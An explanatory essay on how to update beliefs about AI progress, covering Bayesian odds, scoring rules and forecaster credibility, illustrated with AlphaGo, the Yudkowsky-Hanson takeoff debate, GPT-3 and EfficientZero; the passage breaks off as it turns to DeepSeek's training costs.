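# Updating on AI progress: technical details or forecasters' track records

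## What are the two ways to learn from a new AI result?

Updating on AI progress means revising one's estimate of how likely a claim about AI is to be true in response to new evidence. That evidence is often a single result, such as a system passing a test or solving a problem that no earlier system could. An observer can study how the developers obtained the result, or find out who predicted it and give that person's other views more weight. Most people who follow the field do some of both, but two people who agree on every fact about a result can still disagree about which kind of evidence should change their views.

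Suppose a developer announces a new model that has passed a test of research-level mathematics no earlier model could pass. In January, forecaster A had put the chance of a pass by December at 90 per cent, and forecaster B at 30 per cent. Ruth and Owen both see the news. Ruth reads the technical report to learn which data the developer trained the model on, how much computing power it used and how many attempts it allowed per problem. Owen skips the report and shifts his own expectations for next year towards A's, because he remembers that A expected the pass and B did not.

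Ruth has learned something about this model. If the developer let it try each problem a thousand times and kept the best answer, she knows that the pass may not carry over to work where nobody can pick out the best answer. But she may misread the report, or the report may omit the one fact that mattered, and it contains little about what the next model will do. Owen has learned something about A, which he can use on questions unrelated to this model. But he has only one correct forecast to go on. A may have been lucky, may say 90 per cent to every question about AI, or may have been right for a false reason, which is the easiest error to miss.

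### Updating by odds

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that connects evidence with belief, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one theory divided by the probability of its rival before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* also calls the Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the first theory is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

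Suppose that A and B got their numbers from different theories. A holds that more data and computing power bring broad ability (the scaling theory). B holds that each advance comes from engineering aimed at a particular test (the patchwork theory). Owen begins with odds of 1 to 4 on the scaling theory, a probability of 20 per cent. A pass had a 90 per cent chance under the scaling theory and a 30 per cent chance under the patchwork theory, so the likelihood ratio is 3. His new odds are 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. The numbers come from a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), in which a positive test more than doubles the probability of illness but the patient is still more likely healthy than sick.

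If B had also given 90 per cent, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed, however impressive the model was. For the same reason, a result that an observer was certain of should not change her view of AI, because that view already took the result into account.

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) states the general law that the probability you hold now must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Before the news, Owen should put the chance of a pass at 42 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). A pass would raise his probability for the scaling theory from 20 per cent to 43, a failure would lower it to about 3, and the weighted average is 20. People who are already confident in the theory can expect a small increase, but they must lower their probability much more if the confirmation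 fails to come. Someone who starts at 95 per cent gains about 3 points from a pass and loses 22 from a failure.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied this to new models, using the then-hypothetical GPT-6 as his example. Suppose a person is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it is not. That person should already put the overall chance of catastrophe at 42 per cent. When the model is released, their estimate will rise by 8 points if it is scary smart or, less probably, fall by 32 if it is not. A person can therefore reasonably guess the direction of their next update. The mistake is to expect a stronger model, leave that expectation out of the current estimate, and then become alarmed when the model arrives.

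Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had given a 5 per cent probability to catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent probability to the relevant advanced systems arriving by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8 per cent once such systems existed, but on reflection he expected to be more worried than that when facing one. He also says that nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their probability for a claim will later double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise, the probability they expect to hold later, on average, would be higher than the one they hold now.

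### Scores, calibration and credibility

The technical details of a result are the facts about how the developers got it: architecture, training data, computing power (compute), tools, test conditions and scoring. A track record is a forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes, including the misses. A forecaster's fame can't replace a track record. In a Project Syndicate column, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, described sceptics' worry that the mass media care more about pleasing their audience than about reasoned debate, so well-known pundits might even be worse forecasters than obscure ones.

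Comparing track records requires a forecasting score, a rule that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to "play the system" by stating something other than what they believed. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the Brier score for yes-or-no questions as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For the pass, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.49. (Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, so his scale runs from 0 to 2.) A forecaster who believes p but states q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when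 they state what they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, A scores 0.15 and B 1.74, a gap of about 1.6 bits, where each bit is a doubling of the odds. That gap is the logarithm of 3, the likelihood ratio from Owen's calculation (90 divided by 30), so the same ratio measures how far the pass favours A's theory over B's and how far A outscored B. Over several forecasts, the bits add up. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on extreme claims. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses logarithmic-type scores, according to *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the AI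 Alignment Forum.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. In one series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80 per cent or more. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19.

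Credibility is how much weight a forecaster's word deserves, given their track record, expertise and incentives. Deference means moving one's own probability towards someone else's because that person holds it. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, Goldman (2001) treats an expert's opinion like any other evidence. Its likelihood ratio compares how probable it is that the expert would believe the claim if it were true with how probable that would be if it were false. He concludes that if C repeats whatever expert A says, C's agreement adds no evidence, because once A's opinion is known, C is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. If Owen found twenty commentators who had all taken their view from A, he would be wrong to count them and A as twenty-one separate opinions.

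### AI, the theory and the person

People who ask what a result shows may be asking one of three questions. The first is what AI systems can now do, at what cost and under which conditions. The second is how far to shift the odds between theories of AI progress, such as scaling and patchwork. The third is how much weight to give A's next forecast.

The answers can differ widely for the same event. Suppose that the test problems had leaked into the model's training data. A's score still improves, because A forecast that a model would pass and one did, but the result now shows little about mathematical ability. Or suppose that B's patchwork theory is correct, but B did not know that the developer had tripled its engineering staff. B's record gets worse, but the error doesn't count against the theory. And if A had copied the 90 per cent forecast from a betting market, the pass should raise Owen's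 opinion of the market much more than his opinion of A's judgement.

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about theories and the people who hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it afterwards. This is puzzling under the odds form of Bayes' rule, because the likelihood ratio doesn't include when the prediction was made. One explanation is that a prediction also gives evidence about the person who made it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Paradox of Predictivism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Eric Barnes, reports his central idea that predictions are made by people who endorse hypotheses, and that anyone judging the hypotheses should take those endorsements into account. A's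 willingness to state 90 per cent in January is some evidence that A had good grounds, including grounds that Owen cannot see. A correct call then supports the theory by supporting A's judgement, though how much credit one call earns is a separate question.

### The case for each approach

The argument for reading the technical details is that knowing how the model passed can change the size of the update or even reverse it. The 90 per cent chance of a pass on the scaling theory might consist of 80 points for a pass through broad training and 10 for a pass through engineering built for this test. The 30 per cent chance on the patchwork theory might consist of 10 points for broad training and 20 for engineering. If Ruth finds broad training in the report, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 10, and prior odds of 1 to 4 on the scaling theory become 2 to 1. If she finds test-specific engineering,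 the ratio is 10 to 20 and the odds fall to 1 to 8. Owen, who knows only that the model passed, moves to 3 to 4 in both cases, so in the second he moves towards a forecaster whose theory the full evidence counts against.

This argument assumes that Ruth can tell which case she is in. Goldman doubts that laypeople often can. Much of an expert's argument consists of what he calls esoteric statements, which an outsider cannot check, and the outsider also struggles to judge how strongly the stated evidence supports the conclusion. At best she can watch two experts argue and notice that only one answers every objection. Goldman accepts this as a sign of expertise, but a fragile one, since trained debaters can imitate it. Incentives make the problem worse, because the company that built the model usually writes the technical report. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues (1999)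 of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors had unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

Hindsight is also a danger, because a reader who learns the details only after the result can fit almost any of them to the view she already held. Yudkowsky's essay cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that both a bad life and a good life had counted as proof of guilt, since witches were said to pretend to virtue. Ruth does something similar if she takes heavy computing power as proof that scaling works, but would have taken light computing power as proof that the methods are improving fast. Writing her predictions down first, as A and B did in January, would protect her from this.

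That is much of the case for track records, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best source of evidence. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Today only an astronomer can say whether one will occur on a given day, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. A layperson can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something. Owen likewise needs no mathematics to find out whether a model passed a test by December. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half in jest, choosing an economist from among those who accepted an unpopular but later vindicated claim about the first settlement of the Americas. Both this suggestion and the weight Owen can give A on questions far from mathematics tests depend on a general skill at sorting true claims from false ones.

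Track records can mislead even when everyone can see them. An expert who takes on only very hard questions, for example, looks worse than lesser colleagues, as Huang notes in *Track Records*. Her main finding comes from a simulated community of scientists who estimate the bias of a coin. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates with their own level of error. They can all see a complete and accurate record of how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists rank each other by these records but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other, they also average in the beliefs of the best-ranked members. The second community ended up less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few. This gives Owen a reason to find out whether A and the other forecasters he follows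 reached their numbers separately, since a high rank is weaker evidence of a forecaster's own judgement once the forecasters have begun to copy whoever is ahead.

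## What did AlphaGo's design tell observers about future progress?

DeepMind, Google's AI company, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In October 2015 the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one (Taylor 2016, *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*). DeepMind had published the design before the second match, and many people had predicted when a computer would win, so observers could update on the method, the forecasters' track records or both. People argued longer about the method. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it supported his view of how AI would develop, while the economist Robin Hanson thought it showed very little either way.

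### How the two programs worked

A program can't examine every line of play in Go, whose search space is more than a googol (10 to the power of 100) times larger than that of chess (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). AlphaGo used two neural networks to make the search manageable. The policy network predicted the next move, so the search could ignore moves that a good player would hardly consider. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo combined the networks using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which used them to guide simulations of many continuations from the current position. It then played the move that had done best in the simulations.

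DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time (the previous record was 44 per cent). Imitation alone would not beat the best humans, so DeepMind had versions of the network play each other and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens choices that lead to wins. It then used the improved policy networks to train the value network. Without search, the policy network could beat leading Go programs that relied on enormous search trees. The full program, on a single machine, lost one of 500 games against other programs.

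AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was simpler than AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list the parts they removed: the human games, the hand-engineered features of the board, the second network, and the "rollouts", fast random games that other programs used to guess the winner. A single network now both suggested moves and predicted the winner. It started from random play. At each turn, a search looked ahead and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network's suggestions towards the search's moves and its predictions towards the actual result of the game. Each improvement to the network made the next search stronger.

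For AlphaZero, a later version of the same method, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training tries to make small. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, it is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's predicted result and z is the actual result. For each possible move, p is the probability the network gave it and π is the probability the search gave it. The two parts resemble scores used for human forecasters. One is a squared error, like the Brier score, for the network's forecast of the result, and the other is a logarithmic score for its forecast of the search's choice.

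After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reports that expert observers found this stunning, because one might have expected a program that began with random moves in such a large game to search blindly forever. But DeepMind had given the program the rules and tuned its search settings. It also turned each training position into eight by using rotations and reflections of the board, which don't change a Go position's meaning.

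### How far off experts had put the win

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the Nature paper on the first AlphaGo program, called its win over Fan Hui a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Rémi Coulom, who designed the rival program Crazy Stone, had given Wired a similar estimate. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept up that rate.

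Other informed people had expected it sooner. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the Future of Life Institute republished just before the Lee match, Miles Brundage wrote that he knew of no rigorous survey behind the ten-year figure. About a year earlier, he had asked Michael Bowling, who had developed the program that essentially solved one form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling had said five years at most. Specialists in game AI had agreed at a meeting that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. And in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. (Progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita might have named a later date had he repeated the exercise.) The claim that experts were wrong by a decade is therefore fair for some experts, mainly the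 ones whom journalists and DeepMind quoted.

Professional Go players did worse, although they had seen the Fan Hui result. Asia Pacific Memo reports that the top professionals, Lee included, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory, and that Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, had predicted 5–0 or 4–1. The day before the first game, the crowds on Metaculus and a similar website, Good Judgment Open, put AlphaGo's chances at about 65 per cent. The professionals knew far more about Go than most people on those sites, but they couldn't work out from that knowledge how much the program had improved since October.

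Brundage's analysis was otherwise about chips and ratings, but he also took the apparent confidence of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as evidence, because Hassabis could compare the current program with the October one. Deferring to him was reasonable here because the relevant technical detail was not public. But Hassabis's inside knowledge had limits. In an interview quoted in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, he said that a program learning from random play would take longer to train, "maybe a few months". AlphaGo Zero, which learned this way, surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol in three days of training.

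### How much came from hardware, data and effort

Brundage mainly asked how much of AlphaGo's lead came from a better algorithm. DeepMind had tested the program on different numbers of processors (CPUs) and graphics chips (GPUs), on which neural networks usually run. Brundage calculated that the smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, would rank only slightly above the best earlier programs, and perhaps not above the very newest. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more hardware than any earlier Go program he could find had used. From the smallest version to the largest, AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the distance from amateur to professional.

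Brundage made similar adjustments for data and people. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of games played on an internet server. A team of 15 to 20 built it, while one or two people at Facebook worked on a competing program, darkforest, that gained two or three ranks in a few months. Some of DeepMind's researchers were also experts in computer Go, so human knowledge of the game shaped the search for an algorithm even where the algorithm was general. He said he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had taken its existing program for Atari video games, applied it to Go and got the same result.

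These details lowered his opinion of the new algorithm, because part of the jump came from comparing a huge cluster with small ones, but raised his opinion of how far such methods could go with more hardware. He extended the relationship between GPUs and rating to about five minutes of calculation per move and got a rating near Lee's, without assuming any improvement in the algorithm. He admitted that the trend might flatten at higher levels, but thought a crude projection was better than none.

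Brundage couldn't settle how AlphaGo compared with its rivals on equal hardware, because the programs used different mixtures of chips and Facebook's had gone offline. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) later separated algorithmic progress from hardware more cleanly in image recognition. It held performance fixed at the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, and measured how much computation it took to train a network that good. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44. The method answers Brundage's question, though the figure itself can't be applied to Go.

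Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance despite containing only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI. The page also includes the questions of how many designs DeepMind had tried and how good the second-best one was. If the discarded versions had improved steadily, the jump would partly reflect what the company chose to publish.

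Brundage also protected himself against hindsight, as Ruth could have, by writing down in advance what would change his mind. He wrote that a win over Lee should increase confidence that deep reinforcement learning scales, and that a loss would suggest some kinds of thinking are hard for it. He would consider the methods more general if self-play alone proved sufficient, or if policy and value networks reached superhuman level in other games. AlphaGo won the match, AlphaGo Zero met the self-play condition, and by December 2017 AlphaZero had met it in chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

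### What Yudkowsky inferred from the design

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", the possibility that one AI system improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected capability gains to be fast and local, driven by a few insights in one project. Hanson expected them to be spread across many firms that would share components and sell them to each other.

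During the Lee match, Yudkowsky (2016) claimed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that everything about AlphaGo fitted the local picture of AI progress. One company with a big insight had leapt ahead of its competitors without needing to buy parts from firms that sold Go programs. He had also argued that AlphaGo's odd-looking moves were too good for humans to understand, but he added a warning after it unexpectedly lost the fourth game, because some of those moves now appeared to be plain mistakes.

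Yudkowsky (2017) made a stronger claim a year and a half later in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, based on the new design. He thought its simplicity counted against Hanson, who had doubted that "architecture" mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components. AlphaGo Zero had one network and no handcrafted features, and it was the strongest version yet. Discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had also improved it, though Yudkowsky read Hanson as saying that such knowledge would prevent sudden gains. Within about two years, and without any self-improving AI, computer Go had gone from never coming close to a professional to being far better than all of them.

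He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, while facts about the real world take a long time to collect. He replied that humans had needed centuries to learn Go even with that advantage. He said that if Hanson's side now wanted to base its argument on how slowly real-world knowledge accumulates, it should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

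Yudkowsky's post begins by saying that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", Google's special chips for neural networks. This is correct but easy to misread, because four chips ran the finished program when it played, and training it took far more. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the cost of training at roughly $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and OpenAI calculated a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues report using 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the networks, compared with four in matches. So "three days" means three days on equipment that few organisations had. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he said that Google's chips might be one reason why nobody else could build the program. If so, one company was still ahead of the others, but at least as much because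 of its capital as its insight.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a real advance but said it had little bearing on the dispute. He argued that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical models. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more to follow. But all the earlier tools together had not come close to human-level general intelligence, and he saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed.

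He agreed that architecture can matter a great deal within a simple tool. But he argued that programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, where the main difficulty is usually managing the complexity, and the overall architecture matters less than many small details. This was what he had meant by saying that architecture wasn't the key to general AI. A team that found one more tool, even a very good one, would still lack the rest of the combination, so it could not overtake the whole world. He conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

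Hanson had made a related point about the first AlphaGo in 2016 by comparing firms with nations. A firm can make a sudden advance in one product with a small, secretive team. Nations grow more steadily because their economies combine so many products that no one innovation moves them much. Hanson argued that an AI with human-level ability across most of the economy's mental work would be as broad as a nation's economy. A Go program is only as broad as a single product, so a sudden jump in Go fit the usual pattern. He suggested that if Yudkowsky believed AI software was different, Yudkowsky should assemble a dataset of software innovations and show that some AI programs combined unusual breadth with unusually large jumps.

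A reader objected that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence, when it had to be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson replied with an analogy: a large terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent or more deadly, but each day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, so the whole record may cancel out. By conservation of expected evidence, the same reasoning applies to AI progress. Suppose that one theory gives a 40 per cent chance of a major new tool in any year and another gives 20 per cent. A year with such a tool doubles the odds on the first theory, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.75 (60 divided by 80). After one year with a major tool and two without, the odds are only about 12 per cent higher than at the start, and a third year without one takes them below their starting level.

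The reply works only if the other years had few major advances. Another reader pointed out that the same family of neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games, and counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point. Hanson's argument is a good reason to count all the advances rather than only the most famous one, but it doesn't establish how many there are.

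### Losing the bet and claiming the evidence

Yudkowsky admitted in a 2017 post that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, "because reality held a more extreme position than I did". It looks as if he was wrong about AlphaGo and then claimed it as support for his position.

A forecaster can lose a bet on an event that still supports their theory over a rival's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yudkowsky's theory gave such an early AlphaGo win a 20 per cent chance and Hanson's gave it 5 per cent. A person who believed Yudkowsky's theory would bet against the win at even odds, lose the money and receive a poor Brier score of 0.64. The win would still favour Yudkowsky's theory by a likelihood ratio of 4, because Hanson's theory gave it an even lower probability.

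The 5 per cent figure is the weak point, because Hanson never gave such a number in the exchange. He held that small teams often make large jumps in single products. If his theory also implied a 20 per cent chance of the win, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Yudkowsky is left with only the lost bet. Yudkowsky had some basis for a lower figure. In 2008 he pointed out that AI companies weren't trading components, and Hanson answered (in Yudkowsky's paraphrase) that this would change as the technology improved. By 2016 the technology had improved, but DeepMind had still built its program largely on its own. That supports a ratio somewhat above 1, but not a much higher one, because AlphaGo is a single narrow program and the disagreement is about broad ones.

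The phrase "more extreme than I did" also implies that all possible views lie on one line between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A result that surprises both of them may instead favour a third view, such as Brundage's view that an unusually large investment brought forward an advance that was already coming. AlphaGo Zero fits this view less well than AlphaGo does, because its predecessor was already the product of that investment and the simpler design still beat it in every game.

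The bet should count against Yudkowsky's credibility on timing. He wrote in January 2016 that he had earlier named a neural network playing Go above trend as a warning sign, but only in private conversation, so outsiders can't give him much credit for it. His later memory of the betting is also in dispute. He recalled siding with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, who gave AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance against Lee. That doesn't match the public averages near 65 per cent, although those included many people who were not superforecasters.

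### What would have changed minds, and what came next

Readers of the 2017 exchange asked each other what evidence would change their views. One who leaned towards Hanson named a confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. Another reader would have thought foom less likely if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own structure and saw no large improvement. A third would have thought it more likely if the speed of human thought turned out to account for 90 per cent of the time spent on important research.

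Long-run data on complexity would require a way to measure it, and readers didn't agree on one. AlphaGo Zero is more complicated than linear regression but simpler than most commercial software. One reader suggested the size of the compiled program as a crude measure. Another warned that if the missing ingredient always turned out to be more complex than whatever DeepMind had just built, calling it complex was uninformative.

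Chess provided an early test of how well outsiders could forecast from the design. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2017 post, Zvi thought that AlphaGo Zero's method should carry over to chess almost unchanged. Another commenter, gjm, expected Stockfish, a leading conventional program, to win on equal hardware. gjm reasoned that a fast, simple search should beat a slow, subtle one because a chess board is small and a quick count of the pieces gives a good idea of who is ahead. That December, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. But gjm roughly estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times the processing power, enough to account for the result if Stockfish could have used it. Since gjm had specified equal hardware before the match, the result left that forecast untested.

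AlphaZero is better evidence of generality than either Go program, since it used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for three games. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and drew two. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play Go. AlphaZero's algorithm is therefore a general method for building narrow systems. Brundage had already distinguished such methods from methods for building general systems, which were the subject of Hanson's claim.

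Language models came closer to that claim. In a later comment on the same post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of Yudkowsky's argument also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard architecture with a lot of compute beat more specialised programs at many kinds of task, then improved substantially when OpenAI made it bigger. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else, a real lead but far short of outgrowing the world. These models also learned from human writing, which AlphaGo Zero had done without. Another commenter had expected this in 2017, because a Go player can find everything it needs on the board, while a general AI would have to learn most of what it knew from people.

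## When do technical details change what a recent result means?

Knowing how developers got a result changes how we should update on it only when that method was more likely under one theory than under its rivals. Even then, close readers can agree about the method and still disagree about the theories, as they did with GPT-3.

### GPT-3: the same design, much larger

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It had been trained only to predict the next word of internet text, but it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after reading a few examples. OpenAI had changed little except the size. GPT-3 had almost the same architecture as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), 175 billion in all. Someone who didn't know this might have guessed that OpenAI had invented a new way to learn.

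nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, thought this took most of the interest out of the result. The author, a pseudonymous writer and a keen user of GPT-2, argued that GPT-2 had been an advance because it showed the power of larger networks when few people knew of it. Other groups had since reached 17 billion parameters, so another improvement from another increase was no surprise. He also doubted that the examples taught the model much. On one group of language tests, the first example helped and later ones added little. For arithmetic, OpenAI had supplied 50 solved problems, and he asked what the fiftieth could convey that the first 49 had not. A model that had picked up ordinary addition from its training text would not need them. A model that could learn any invented arithmetic from examples would have a remarkable general ability, and he later suggested testing for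 it with sums in which the symbols had new meanings.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. He reasoned that if a plain, two-year-old design had gained new abilities, size must have produced them. He had previously thought the gains were already tailing off and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 passed that point with no sign of a slowdown, so he expected more from even larger models.

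nostalgebraist wanted to know whether OpenAI had found a new method, and the unchanged architecture showed that it had not. Gwern wanted to know instead whether the old method would keep working at a size nobody had tried, and the unchanged architecture made GPT-3 a cleaner test of that.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave numbers for his update on GPT-3 in the comments on nostalgebraist's post. His probability that developers could keep scaling up language models rose from about 60 per cent to 90, and his probability that some sort of transformative AI was less than five years away rose from about 20 per cent to 30. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 6 and 1.7 respectively, so he treated GPT-3 as much stronger evidence that scaling could continue than that transformative AI was less than five years away.

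Another commenter, dxu, pointed to graphs of tasks on which scores had stayed flat as the models grew and then jumped at the largest size. He thought that still larger models might jump on other tasks too. nostalgebraist thought the jumps were noise. dxu also suspected hindsight bias, because nobody who called the results unsurprising had predicted the graphs. The same complaint applies equally to enthusiasts. nostalgebraist later stood by most of his criticisms, but admitted that he had been too sure that large models were fundamentally like small ones.

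He made a better argument, about test conditions, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than it showed when prompted with a few examples, or its extra size had helped very little. The published scores could not distinguish between these explanations, so they were poor evidence for either side.

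### EfficientZero: two thousand times better, or four

In November 2021, Yudkowsky read about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames. He wrote to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that if the claim was true, it was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. Christiano held that progress seldom comes in giant jumps when many people work on a problem, and that this would also apply to transformative AI.

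Christiano and Yudkowsky then went through the details in their published exchange. Yudkowsky had warned from the start that the raw ratio of 2,000 might mislead, because MuZero had used its extra frames to reach a higher level of play. The relevant comparison was how many frames MuZero would need to match EfficientZero, and Gwern guessed about four times as many. Christiano suspected that the figure was higher. But he guessed that MuZero had itself been a twofold improvement on the year before, and that the year before that had brought a fourfold one. If Gwern's guess and Christiano's are right, the successive improvements were fourfold, twofold and fourfold, which does not look like a break in the trend.

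MuZero was also the wrong program to compare EfficientZero with. SPR, from a much smaller academic group, had been the best at learning from so few frames. It learned to predict the next state of the game in detail, while MuZero predicted less but searched ahead. EfficientZero combined the two strengths. MuZero's internal model of the game had learned from rewards and other single numbers. EfficientZero also compared the state its model predicted with the state it computed from the next real frame, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. Beth Barnes, who quoted the passage explaining this in the discussion, found the idea so obvious that she couldn't see why DeepMind had not already tried it. People had been discussing it since about 2018.

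Christiano took the fact that nobody had tried such an obvious idea as a sign that the problem was neglected and had little money in it, and his theory allowed jumps in progress on such problems. Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to advanced AI might be just as neglected until shortly before it succeeded. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this being false. He expected that anything close to transformative AI would have attracted far more work than language models had in 2021.

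Knowing how hard DeepMind had tried on this task could have settled more than the frame count did, but nobody in the conversation knew. If DeepMind had made a similar effort and failed, Christiano would have given a newcomer only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress. He conceded that the result was evidence for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky's expectations were even slightly more spread out than his own, but, like Hanson after AlphaGo Zero, he wanted to count the modest improvements as well. If Yudkowsky's theory gave big jumps a 20 per cent chance and Christiano's gave them 10, about six modest results would cancel one jump, whereas the frame count alone had seemed enough to refute Christiano's theory.

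### DeepSeek: a low cost on a falling curve

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million hours of chip time, worth $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. In January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the story spread that a Chinese company had caught up with its American rivals for about $6 million. Many people compared that figure with the billions those rivals were spending and concluded that advanced AI had suddenly become cheap.

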